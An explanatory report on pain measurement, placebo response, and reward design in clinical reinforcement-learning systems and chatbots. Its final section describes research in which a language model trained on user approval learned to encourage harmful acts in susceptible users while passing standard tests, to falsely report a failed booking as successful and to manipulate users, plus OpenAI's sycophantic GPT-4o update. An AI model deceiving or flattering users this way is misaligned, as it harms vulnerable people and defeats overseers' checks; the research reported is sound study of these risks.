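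### The sciatica trial

The manufacturer, Vertex, then tested the drug in painful lumbosacral radiculopathy (sciatica), in which a damaged nerve root in the lower back causes pain down the leg. It randomly assigned 218 people to suzetrigine or placebo for 12 weeks and announced the results in December 2024. Average leg pain fell by 2.02 points in the 102 patients analyzed on the drug and by 1.98 points in the 100 on placebo.

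Vertex nevertheless announced that the trial had met its primary endpoint, because that endpoint was the change within the suzetrigine group. The placebo group's improvement was just as statistically significant, so placebo would have met the same endpoint. According to Fierce Biotech's *Vertex's pain trial hits endpoint but sinks stock*, the company's chief operating officer had explained a month earlier that a proper comparison with placebo would need a very large and slow study. Vertex wanted a quick study to help it predict whether the drug worked and decide the size of the next trial. After the announcement, its shares fell 12% before the market opened.

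The company noted that it had not designed the trial to compare the two groups, but the figures allow a rough comparison. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about two points in each group, which puts the drug's advantage between −0.5 and 0.6 points. A small benefit remains possible, but a benefit of a full point is unlikely.

Suzetrigine also did not benefit from functional unblinding. Side effects were less common on the drug than on placebo (22.9% vs. 32.4%), so patients had little basis for guessing which they were taking.

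### Sorting the sites by their placebo results

In Vertex's *Special Call* (2024) with investors, chief executive Reshma Kewalramani blamed the result on a high placebo response at some of the trial's sites. After seeing the data, the company had separated sites where pain on placebo fell by more than two points from those where it fell by less. At the sites with the smaller placebo response, about 40% of the total, pain fell by 1.86 points with suzetrigine, which was 0.75 to 1 point more than with placebo. Kewalramani called this the true effect of the drug, but she also said the analysis could suggest a hypothesis, not prove one.

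Sorting sites by their placebo response can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a trial has 20 identical sites, each with five patients on the drug and five on placebo. Pain falls by an average of two points in both groups, with a standard deviation of two. By chance, the average fall on placebo will be below two points at about half the sites, and across those sites it will be about 1.3. The average fall on the drug there will still be about two points, because the sorting didn't use the drug patients' results. The useless drug therefore appears to beat placebo by about 0.7 points, nearly as much as suzetrigine did.

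Philip Nadeau, an analyst on the call, reasoned that if the drug beat placebo at 40% of sites but tied with it overall, placebo must have beaten the drug by about a point at the rest. Kewalramani replied that placebo did better by only about 0.2 points at those sites, which she took as a sign that the finding was not due to chance. But for her numbers to fit the overall result, the low-placebo sites, where the drug did better, must have had only about a quarter of the patients. Those sites would then have been smaller than average, and average results vary most by chance at small sites.

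She also found it reassuring that patients on suzetrigine improved by about two points at both kinds of site, which is what chance would produce. If staff at some sites had raised patients' hopes, patients on the drug should have improved more there too, since they heard the same encouragement and didn't know what they were taking. The exception would be a drug whose benefit shrinks as the placebo response grows, as in the invented example.

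Kewalramani had better evidence from outside the trial. In an earlier study of a related Vertex drug for another kind of nerve pain, pain fell by about two points on the drug and one on placebo. Low-placebo sites in the sciatica trial also had more patients taking anti-inflammatory drugs, which might be a real difference or another artifact of how the sites were sorted.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

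Vertex had planned a phase 3 sciatica trial designed to control the placebo response better. It dropped the plan in August 2025 after the FDA indicated that it saw no path to approval for nerve pain in general, according to pharmaphorum's *Vertex is smarting from a pain portfolio setback*. The prospect of that broader approval had been the commercial reason for studying sciatica. On the same day, Fierce Biotech's *Vertex drops aspiring Journavx follower in acute pain after phase 2 failure* reported that a successor drug targeting the same channel had failed in acute pain.

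The company turned to pain from diabetic nerve damage and added a second phase 3 trial for that condition. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of Efficacy and Safety of Suzetrigine (SUZ) for Pain* lists a target of 734 patients. If half of them take placebo and their results vary as much as in the sciatica trial, the new trial will have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point advantage over placebo. It could therefore succeed even if the benefit is too small for many patients to notice.

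In August 2026 Vertex (2026) expected both diabetes trials to finish enrolling by the end of the year. The first also includes an established drug for comparison, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06628908* gives its completion date as May 2027. Nobody has repeated the sciatica trial, so Vertex's explanation for that trial's result remains untested.

### Choosing sites and patients

Kewalramani told investors that the sciatica trial had used the conventional methods of controlling placebo response. Vertex had kept the number of sites small, trained their staff, had the staff train patients, and applied the entry criteria carefully. Pain in the placebo group still fell by nearly two points. It might have fallen further without these precautions, but the trial had no comparison that could test this.

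Trials can select patients using pain diaries kept before treatment. Farrar and colleagues (2014) analyzed nerve-pain trials and found that people whose ratings varied more from day to day were more likely to improve on placebo, but no more likely to improve on the drug. Some of them probably enrolled in a bad week and then returned to their usual level of pain. Others may use the scale inconsistently. Excluding people with variable ratings should make the measurement more precise, but the result then applies only to people with steady ratings, who are only some of the patients a doctor treats.

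A company can defensibly choose sites before a trial, using records of how consistently each site collects ratings, but choosing them after the trial based on their placebo results improves only the chance of a favorable result.

### Placebo run-ins

In a placebo run-in, everyone takes an inert pill for a week or more before the main trial, and investigators exclude those who improve a lot. The sciatica trial had a seven-day run-in, but Vertex used it to measure patients' starting pain.

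The placebo run-in has a poor record in depression, where companies have used it most. Trivedi and Rush (1994) compared antidepressant trials with and without a run-in, and found that it neither lowered the later placebo response nor widened the gap between drug and placebo. A probable reason is that improvement during a week on placebo often predicts little about the next eight weeks. Some of the excluded patients were only recovering from a bad spell, and some who stayed will improve by chance later. Staff also usually know that the first pills are inert, and may encourage patients less until the real trial begins.

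If a run-in worked, it would raise the chance of a positive result by changing who takes part. It doesn't make anyone's ratings more accurate.

### Enriched enrolment with randomized withdrawal

In enriched enrolment, everyone takes the drug during the run-in, instead of placebo. Only those who improve and can tolerate the drug enter the randomized stage, where half stay on it and half switch to placebo.

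Suppose that of 100 patients, 30 improve because of the drug, 30 would improve on anything, and 40 don't improve. An ordinary trial would find improvement in 60% of patients on the drug and 30% on placebo, a gap of 30 percentage points. An enriched trial would give everyone the drug first, then randomly assign only the 60 who improved to stay on it or switch to placebo. If the patients who need the drug relapse on placebo and everyone else stays better, the rates will be 100% on the drug and 50% on placebo, a gap of 50 points for the same drug.

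Trial design can affect whether opioids appear to work. In the review by Froentjes and colleagues, opioids had an advantage in enriched trials but no clear one in ordinary trials lasting 12 weeks or more. Withdrawal may explain part of the advantage in enriched trials.

The larger gap is reasonable evidence about whether a patient doing well on a drug should keep taking it, but poor evidence about whether a new patient should start. The trial also understates side effects, because people who couldn't tolerate the drug have already left.

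### Training patients and staff

Training patients to rate pain accurately comes closest to improving the measurement itself. Treister and colleagues (2018) tested this in 51 people with painful diabetic neuropathy. Some of them practiced rating the pain from different levels of pressure and learned how closely their ratings had followed the pressure. All of them then took the drug pregabalin and a placebo at different times. On placebo, pain fell by 0.29 points in the trained group and 1.48 in the untrained group.

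A patient trained to notice small differences in pain should be less likely to mistake hope for relief. But she may also have learned that staff are checking her answers, and become reluctant to report any change. Her caution would reduce the drug's measured benefit as well as the placebo response. Distinguishing better judgment from reluctance would take a larger trial, designed to show whether training widens the gap between drug and placebo.

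Staff can also learn to avoid raising hopes, for example by saying "We don't know whether this works" instead of "A lot of people do well on this." This probably affects what patients report, because in the earlier asthma trial that Wechsler and colleagues describe, patients on placebo reported better results when they were given a hopeful account.

Cohen, Hassman and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse in people with depression or psychotic disorders. All of them took placebo but believed they might be taking a drug. Before assessments, staff read some of them a script that explained how expectations can influence symptom reports and reminded them that they might be on placebo. Those who heard the script improved less than those who didn't. Because nobody took an active drug, the trial could not show whether the script would help detect a drug's effect.

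Neutral language improves measurement by reducing one outside influence on patients' answers. It also makes a trial less like ordinary care, in which doctors usually encourage their patients, so a drug may do less well in a trial than it would with that encouragement.

### Predicting who will respond

In *Brain and psychological predictors of placebo pill response in chronic pain patients*, Vachon-Presseau and colleagues (2018) tried to identify placebo responders before treatment. They gave inert pills to people with chronic back pain and compared them with a smaller untreated group. Patients who improved on the pills differed from those who did not in brain structure and in how certain brain regions worked together, and most of these differences were already present in scans taken before the first pill. The responders also tended to score higher on openness to experience and on some measures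 of body awareness.

With about 60 people and so many possible predictors, some of the patterns could easily have arisen by chance. The team therefore tested a model from the first trial on new patients. In the second trial, published in 2022, they used it to classify 94 people with back pain as likely or unlikely responders, then randomly assigned them to placebo, the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen or no treatment. Predicted responders had about 15% more pain relief than predicted non-responders, whether they took placebo or naproxen. The model did better for groups than for individuals. Its individual predictions were poor, though somewhat better for non-responders than for responders.

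The drug and placebo effects in that trial appeared to add together. If they generally do, excluding predicted placebo responders lowers improvement equally in both groups and leaves the drug's advantage unchanged. A company would gain only if the remaining patients' results varied less.

Patient interviews may predict placebo response more cheaply than brain scans. Branco and colleagues (2023) built a model from interviews with patients in the first back-pain trial and tested it on interviews recorded before treatment in the second. Patients it classified as responders averaged 30% pain relief on placebo, compared with 3% for the others. Given one actual responder and one non-responder, the model would rank them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did not predict who would improve without treatment, which suggests that its predictions reflected something about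 responding to a pill and not just a tendency to recover. The study was small, and both groups of patients came from the same research program.

### Two uses for the same prediction

A company can use such a model without excluding anyone by calculating each patient's predicted placebo response before the trial and adjusting the results for it. If the prediction accounts for a fifth of the variation between patients, the trial needs about a fifth fewer people, so the 64 per group in the first example would become 51. The adjustment makes the estimate of the drug's benefit more precise without systematically making it bigger, because random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of likely responders.

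Regulators accept this kind of adjustment in principle. FDA guidance from 2023 allows companies to adjust for patients' pre-treatment characteristics if they specify the method in advance. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a procedure that adjusts for a computer model's forecast of how each patient would do in the control group. Neither is specifically about placebo response. The adjustment also can't correct for functional unblinding, because that happens after the trial has begun, when patients notice the drug's effects and their expectations change.

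A pain clinic has no placebo group, but it could use the same prediction to avoid giving its treatments too much credit. If a patient's pain falls by three points and the model predicted a two-point fall on placebo, the clinic would credit the drug with about one point. This is only a rough guess for a single patient.

If the clinic's income depended on lower pain scores, it could use the model to recruit likely placebo responders and describe each treatment to them in the most hopeful terms. Its pain scores would fall without any change in the drugs, since predicted responders improved more on naproxen too. A doctor could also use the prediction honestly, by offering an open-label placebo to someone likely to benefit from one.

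Drug companies studied human suggestibility because it interfered with their measurements, and they have little commercial need to know what it consists of. The back-pain models were trained on patients' own ratings, so patients who felt less pain and patients who only reported less would both have counted as responders. Either response narrows the gap between drug and placebo.

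## Algorithms rewarded when patients report less pain

The models that predict placebo response leave the choice of treatment to a person. In reinforcement learning, software makes that choice itself or recommends one, receives a score, and adjusts its later choices to score higher. Four terms describe the process:

- The state is the information available when the software has to choose, such as a patient's latest pain rating and pulse.
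- An action is one of the options open to it, such as a dose of morphine.
- The reward is the number that follows, which may depend on what the patient reports next.
- The policy is the rule that links each state to an action. Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward.

Training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's. A drug that earns 3 points today and nothing afterwards is worth 3. One that earns 2 points a day for three days is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the policy will favor the second drug. This discount matters for opioids because their harms can appear long after the relief. At this rate, a reward ten days away counts for about a thousandth of today's. Dependence that took months to develop would barely affect the policy, even if the reward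 accounted for it.

Software can learn by treating patients and recording the results, or from records of what doctors did. Learning from records exposes nobody to bad experiments, but the records can't show how the same patient would have done on a different dose.

### Morphine in intensive care

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine* (Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues, 2019) describes a research system trained on records of 6,843 intensive-care admissions at one center. The system never treated a patient. For every hour, its inputs included the patient's pain score, heart rate, breathing rate and other painkillers, and it chose one of 14 options, from no morphine to an injection of more than 20 mg.

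The reward gives equal weight to pain, heart rate and breathing rate. The pain part is 1 − 2p/10, where p is the pain score, so it runs from 1 for no pain to −1 for the worst imaginable. For a patient taking b breaths a minute, the breathing part is:

2/(1 + e^−(b − 12)) − 2/(1 + e^−(b − 20)) − 1

This is nearly 1 at 16 breaths a minute, about 0 at 12 or 20 (the limits of the team's acceptable range), and close to −1 well outside that range. The heart-rate part has the same shape, with limits of 60 and 100 beats a minute.

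| Change after a dose | Value before | Value after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain falls from 7 to 2 | −0.40 | 0.60 | +1.00 |
| Breathing slows from 16 to 13 | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.47 |
| Breathing slows from 14 to 10 | 0.76 | −0.76 | −1.52 |
| Breathing slows from 8 to 4 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.04 |

Suppose a dose lowers a patient's pain from 7 to 2 without changing her heart rate. With each part of the formula weighted one-third, the reward for that hour rises by about 0.18 if her breathing slows from 16 to 13 breaths a minute, but falls by about 0.17 if it slows from 14 to 10. The formula therefore discourages doses that push breathing below the acceptable range.

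But the penalty levels off as breathing becomes dangerously slow. A drop from 8 breaths a minute to 4 lowers the reward by only 0.04, while a one-point fall in pain raises it by 0.2. Four breaths a minute is an emergency, yet a dose that had both effects would still increase that hour's reward. The records probably contain few such cases, so it is hard to guess what the trained model would recommend in one.

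The reward also has no term for sedation, delirium or dependence. The algorithm would receive about 0.85, out of a maximum of just under 1, for a confused, barely conscious patient with a pain score of 1, a normal heart rate and 14 breaths a minute. Dependence might become apparent only after the patient had left intensive care, when rewards were no longer calculated.

Doctors gave morphine in 5.8% of the hours in the test records. The model recommended it in 99% of those hours, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because one that recommended morphine every hour would have scored 100%. The model recommended morphine more continuously than doctors gave it. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found this reassuring because earlier research suggested that continuous dosing relieves pain at least as well as separate injections, with no more acute side effects.

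A less reassuring explanation is that the reward falls whenever pain is above zero but includes no penalty for the morphine itself. The comparison with doctors is also unreliable. The team counted only separate injections, which made up 59.4% of morphine administrations, so a patient on a continuous drip could appear to be getting no morphine.

Lopez-Martinez and colleagues could not test whether the model's doses would have been better for patients, because the records contain outcomes only for the doses that doctors chose. Instead, the team compared the model's recommendations with doctors' decisions and with its own understanding of clinical guidelines. It called the work an illustrative example that would need extensive testing before use.

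When an hour had no pain score, the team filled in the last one recorded. The paper does not examine how this would affect a patient too sedated to answer, but it could plausibly cause two kinds of error. If her last score was 7, the model would keep using it and might recommend more morphine until her breathing slowed, a risk already known from the oversedation in Vila's study. If her last score was 2, the software would credit her treatment with good pain relief for every hour she didn't answer, so a dose that left patients unable to answer could look like one that gave lasting relief.

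Morphine can improve a patient's experience, but it doesn't heal the injury or disease causing the pain. If sedated patients stopped rating their pain, the sample of ratings would change, which could also increase the model's reward. The model could only choose doses, so it couldn't talk patients into giving lower ratings.

### A therapist or a recorded message

Letting software experiment on patients is safer when its worst choice is a phone call that doesn't help. John Piette of the University of Michigan and his colleagues tested this approach with cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people with chronic pain to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Their trial, published in 2022, enrolled 278 patients from the veterans' health system who had chronic back pain and offered each ten weeks of therapy. The comparison group had a 45-minute telephone session with a therapist each week.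 For the other group, software chose each week among a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session and a recorded message from the therapist.

Patients in the software group answered automated calls every day. Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) originally planned, in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, to reward the software only for patients' step counts, which they considered an objective measure of physical function. By the time of the trial, they had added two ratings of how much pain interfered with patients' activity and enjoyment of life. Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* that steps and interference each contributed up to 0.5 to the reward. The software used pain intensity to help choose a session, but the reward did not include it.

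Patients read their step counts from pedometers and entered them in answer to "How many steps did you take today?", so the entire reward depended on what patients reported. A change in a patient's standards shouldn't affect a number read from a device, although an embarrassed patient could enter the wrong figure.

To save therapists' time, the team subtracted 0.02 from the reward for a 15-minute session and 0.06 for a 45-minute one. If the reward changes in proportion to the ratings, a one-point improvement on both interference questions is worth 0.05. With step counts unchanged, a 45-minute session would have to beat a recorded message by more than 1.2 points on both questions to earn a higher reward. Gajane and colleagues point out that a large enough deduction could determine the software's choices entirely.

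The algorithm, LinUCB, uses past results to estimate how much reward each option would bring for a patient in a given state. It adds a bonus to the estimates for options it has little data on, so that it doesn't abandon one after a few bad results. LinUCB is a contextual bandit, which means it learns from the reward that follows each choice and does not plan several choices ahead.

According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, disability on a 24-point questionnaire was 0.72 points lower in the software group than in the comparison group after three months (confidence interval 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) and 1.24 points lower after six months (2.48 lower to no difference). Both results met the trial's standard for showing the software-guided program was no worse than standard therapy. More patients in the software group had a meaningful improvement in disability at six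 months (37% against 19%) and in pain intensity (29% against 17%). The program used less than half as much therapist time as standard therapy.

These results are good evidence that the program can save therapists' time without making patients worse off. They are weaker evidence that the software learned to choose sessions well, because the groups also differed in session length and in whether they answered daily calls. A third group with the same calls and randomly chosen sessions would have isolated the effect of the algorithm. The software group was also more likely to complete all ten weeks (82% against 57%), perhaps partly because a recorded message is easier to fit in than a 45-minute conversation.

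The disability questionnaire was separate from the reward, so a type of session that only made patients answer the daily calls more favorably would not automatically have improved the trial's main result. But the questionnaire and the calls both relied on self-report, and patients knew which program they were in.

The sessions could raise the reward by all four routes. Regular walking might improve a patient's physical condition, and coping skills might make the pain less disruptive. A patient might report less interference after a friendly conversation than after a recording, in which case the algorithm would overrate live sessions. If discouraged patients stopped answering the calls, the remaining answers would look better, although patients in this trial responded to 88% of the calls. But the software had no control over what therapists said, so it couldn't learn which words produced better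 ratings.

Gajane and colleagues used data from the trial to simulate 50,000 patient interactions, and found that the algorithm's results for women depended on which questions it used. When the state left out the interference ratings, the average reward was 0.416 for women and 0.434 for men. When it included those ratings but left out the questions about sleep, the average was 0.458 for women and 0.455 for men. The team did not know whether such small gaps matter clinically, and women made up only 12.5% of patients. Equal rewards would not guarantee equal benefit, since men and women might rate the same amount of interference differently.

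### Self-reported opioid misuse

Piette's group used the same algorithm in PowerED, a program for people who had recently misused opioids and had visited a Michigan emergency department for pain. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, 2023) analyzes the algorithm's choices for 228 patients, each enrolled for 12 weeks. Every week, the algorithm chose a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute conversation with a counselor for each patient.

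The software tried to lower a risk score that ran from 1 (best) to 7. In automated calls up to five times a week, patients said how often in the past day they had taken more opioids than prescribed, taken someone else's, or used them for problems such as poor sleep or anxiety. The score started at 1 and rose by 2 for each answer of "several times" and by 1 for each "once or twice", while "not at all" added nothing. For example, a woman who took extra pills several times, never took anyone else's and once used them to sleep would score 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4.

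A patient who said she had taken no opioids all week would score 1. Patients who denied taking any heard other questions instead, so the calls were equally long and lying didn't save time. They might still have lied out of shame or fear of losing a prescription. Piette acknowledges that some patients probably underreported their risks, and that the software had no data on overdoses, emergency visits or the medicines patients were actually taking.

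The reward did not include pain, so a patient who stopped taking her pills and spent the week in severe pain would get the best possible score. She would similarly count as a success under a policy based only on opioid doses.

Conversations with counselors fell from 33.5% of the software's choices in the first five weeks of the program to 16.4% after 125 weeks. Risk scores improved over the same period, mainly among patients who had reported the most misuse at the start. These patients' estimated average score fell from 2.3 in the program's first week to 1.3 after 120 weeks. Piette took this as evidence that the software had learned to make better choices.

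The evidence is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. The patients enrolled at the end were different people from those enrolled at the beginning, and the pandemic had forced staff to recruit some of them by telephone. Piette's analysis accounted for how far each patient had got through the 12 weeks, but not for everything else that changed between 2018 and 2021. The trial's control group could help rule out such changes as the cause, but this analysis covers only the patients who received PowerED.

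The drop in counseling may also be weak evidence of who needed it. Patients already had the best possible score in 81% of the weeks with answers, so the software had little chance to learn which sessions helped. When it predicted equal results, a built-in rule favored recorded calls. Patients also completed only 59% of the conversations the software assigned, which could make counseling look less useful than it was.

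PowerED could change patients' behavior, and a patient who stops taking extra pills is safer even if she feels no better. It could also change what patients admitted, especially if they didn't want to disappoint a counselor. Missing answers were a bigger problem than in the back-pain trial, since patients responded on only 51% of the days they received a call. The share who answered at least one call fell from 90% in their first week to 66% in their twelfth.

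If a patient missed every call in a week, the software used her most recent week of answers. Suppose she reports no misuse in week four, then starts taking extra pills and stops answering the phone. In week eight, the software would still choose her sessions as if she were doing well.

### Settings for a spinal cord stimulator

A spinal cord stimulator is an implant that sends electrical pulses into the spinal cord to mask or block pain signals. Patients can switch between programs and change the intensity with a remote control, but finding the best setting at home takes trial and error. Researchers at IBM and the device maker Boston Scientific built software to help patients find it. *A recommender for the management of chronic pain* (Tchrakian, Zayats and colleagues, 2023) describes its use by 21 patients whose implants had been in place for about four years on average.

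The software recommended a setting through an app, and the patient decided whether to use it. The software chose only from settings she had already used, and its reward was the improvement she reported. It learned separately for each patient because the same pulses can affect two people differently. So it also doesn't matter if one patient's 5 is another's 7, although a patient whose own standards changed could still mislead the software.

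The team compared patients' reports during the 6 to 13 weeks of recommendations with their reports from an equally long period before. Eighteen patients improved, one did not change and two got worse. However, the team counted patients as improved if they had less pain, a better quality of life or both, and as worse only if their pain increased and their quality of life did not improve. A patient with more pain but better sleep, mood and activity could therefore count as improved.

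A broader measure combined patients' answers with movement data from a smartwatch. On this measure, six of the 21 patients spent substantially more time in better overall states, three spent more in worse ones and 12 did neither. Nine patients had already been doing well and had little room to improve. Of the seven with middling results beforehand, five improved.

There was no control group to show how many patients would have improved anyway. The analysis also did not account for whether patients followed the recommendations. If most of the improvement occurred in patients who ignored them, the software would have contributed little to it.

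A better setting can change a patient's experience of pain without treating its cause. A message recommending that setting might also raise her hopes, which could ease the pain or lead her to give it a lower score. The software would count either effect as evidence for the setting. Skipped questionnaires could also distort the results if patients were less likely to answer on bad days.

### Step targets after spine surgery

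A more recent research system has a simpler reward. *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used smartphone data from 67 people recovering from spine surgery to work out how much they should walk each day. The reward is the patient's daily pain score with a minus sign, so a 7 earns −7. The team designed the method so that doctors could see how factors such as age and time since surgery affected its recommendations, but did not use it to guide anyone's recovery.

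The model generally favored walking more than the patient had typically walked before surgery. That agrees with the usual advice to get moving early, but the data can't establish that walking reduced the pain, since people also walk more on days when they hurt less. The model also had no information about medication, so if a patient took a painkiller and then went for a walk, it could attribute the painkiller's effect to the walk.

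The team dropped days with no pain score, and the typical patient answered about 59% of the daily surveys. If a patient walked so much that she was in too much pain to answer the next survey, the data would not show that she had overdone it.

### A proposed standard of evidence

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, September 2026) proposes six stages of evidence for such systems. The stages are one researcher's recommendations, not regulatory requirements, but they help locate the weaknesses of the systems above.

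1. Formulation asks whether the states, actions and reward make clinical sense. The morphine reward has a serious gap here because it leaves out sedation.
2. Identification asks whether the data can support the comparison. The surgery data can't separate the effects of walking from those of painkillers.
3. Estimation asks how well the policy would probably perform, using several methods and stating the uncertainty. The morphine team made no numerical estimate of its model's effect on patients.
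4. Stress testing asks whether the policy survives reasonable changes in the assumptions. If breathing counted three times as much as pain, for instance, the morphine dose that slowed breathing from 16 to 13 would no longer raise the reward.
5. Prospective evaluation asks whether the system helps patients in practice. Piette's back-pain trial provides this evidence for the whole program, though not for the algorithm alone.
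6. Monitoring asks whether the benefit lasts as patients and medical practice change. Piette notes that people may need a different mix of sessions after the pandemic from the one PowerED learned.

Zhao warns that a policy can exploit whatever its reward leaves out and still be mathematically optimal. Zhao would not rely on a large penalty to enforce an absolute safety rule, because other gains can outweigh the penalty. A safer morphine system would block the dose whenever a patient was breathing too slowly or could not be woken, regardless of the last pain score.

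Zhao also cautions that missing responses can signal that patients have disengaged. PowerED could have a counselor call after a week without a response, instead of relying on old answers. The morphine system could prompt a nurse to check on a patient who had stopped rating her pain.

The micro-randomized trial, one of the designs Zhao recommends, repeatedly assigns each patient to options at random. The stimulator app could use it by sometimes recommending the algorithm's choice and sometimes a random one from the patient's usual settings, without telling her which was which. Any trust she had in the app would raise her hopes similarly for both, so a difference in her ratings would be better evidence that the algorithm had found a better setting. She might still recognize a favorite setting by how it felt.

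## Chatbots trained on users' approval or tested as treatment for depression

The software in Piette's trials could choose a patient's session but not what anyone said in it. A chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation, writes every word the patient reads. Companies have used people's ratings of chatbots' replies to train them, and researchers have tested chatbots as a treatment for depression.

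### A model trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model would learn if its reward were users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. They then repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

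1. The model replied to a large batch of simulated users.
2. A language model playing the users rated the replies, and the team labeled especially good ratings thumbs-up and especially bad ones thumbs-down.
3. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.
4. The new version of the model replied to more users.

In the therapy conversations, a simulated user described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated the chatbot's single reply. At first, every user wanted to do something harmful and approved of replies that supported the wish. The model almost always responded sensibly before this training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. Its replies grew more extreme as training went on, and some included practical tips.

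A thumbs-up rates a chatbot's reply, not the user's health, so it is not a patient-reported outcome. It can still be sincere. A man with a drinking problem may like being told that he deserves a drink after a hard week, because the reply makes him feel understood. His drinking problem gets worse, but only the pleasant conversation affects the reward.

### Singling out susceptible users

Many people who seek help want a therapist to talk them out of a harmful plan, so the team added simulated users who approved of good advice. Background descriptions presented some users as independent and others as gullible or heavily reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and to advise everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

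Even such a small group can matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 980 approvals, and encouraging everyone earns 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 1,000 by responding to each accordingly. Targeting the 20 adds little to the reward, but nothing in the reward discourages it.

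Averages are a poor way to detect this. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would expect to find about two with susceptible users. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Opioid oversedation at Vila's hospital was similarly too rare to lower average satisfaction.

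The team tried two remedies. One was to mix examples of safe behavior into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model's harmful behavior in the therapy conversations barely decreased, but its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

In the other, a separate language model removed conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the therapy conversations the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline examples that passed the filter.

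The subtler manipulation appeared in a different task, where the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Without the filter, it learned to tell users, who could not see the error, that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A user would eventually discover a missing booking, but might never suspect that the travel advice was a way to avoid a bad rating.

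### How much the experiment shows about real users

Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and designed the feedback to be exploitable. Their experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can do if some users reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, but not how many real people would do so. The 2% result makes that number less important, though a real susceptible person may give the chatbot fewer clues than a simulated one.

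The Llama model was also small even for 2024, with 8 billion parameters. The team found similar behavior in several versions of another model, Gemma-2, the largest of which had 27 billion. A more capable model might recognize susceptible users more easily, but its developer might also have better ways to prevent the behavior.

Most of the training rewarded replies within one or two turns. When the team tried to optimize conversations over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the harmful behavior did not increase much further. A depression score may arrive weeks after the words that affected it, so training a chatbot on such scores would be technically harder than training it on instant ratings.

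### OpenAI's flattering update

Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

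The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also acknowledged that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

The case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because they were one of several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company also did not report that the model had singled out susceptible people. But unlike the simulated experiment, the case involved real users of a widely used product.

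Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. The users liked it. Since users' approval was part of the reward, this was weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, which was a more independent warning, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

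OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when a user follows bad advice and regrets it a week later, but it would help less if the chatbot had persuaded the user that the advice was good.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that people approve of flattery. The 11 leading models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. A system trained on their ratings would have learned to take their side, although they were discussing quarrels rather than seeking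 treatment for depression.

Companies have since released much more capable models, but sycophancy persists. In November 2026, *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, said chatbots still tend to flatter users and reinforce their views, and that no single setting turns this off. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, so many young people are exposed to this.

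### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built the chatbot Therabot specifically for therapy. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list that received access after the study ended. They measured depression with the PHQ-9.

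| Time since the start | Average fall with Therabot | Average fall on the waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.1 points | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.9 points | 4.2 points | 3.7 points |

England's talking therapy service counts a fall of 6 points as reliable improvement in a single patient. But people on the waiting list in the trial improved too, so Therabot accounted for only a little over half of its users' improvement at four weeks.

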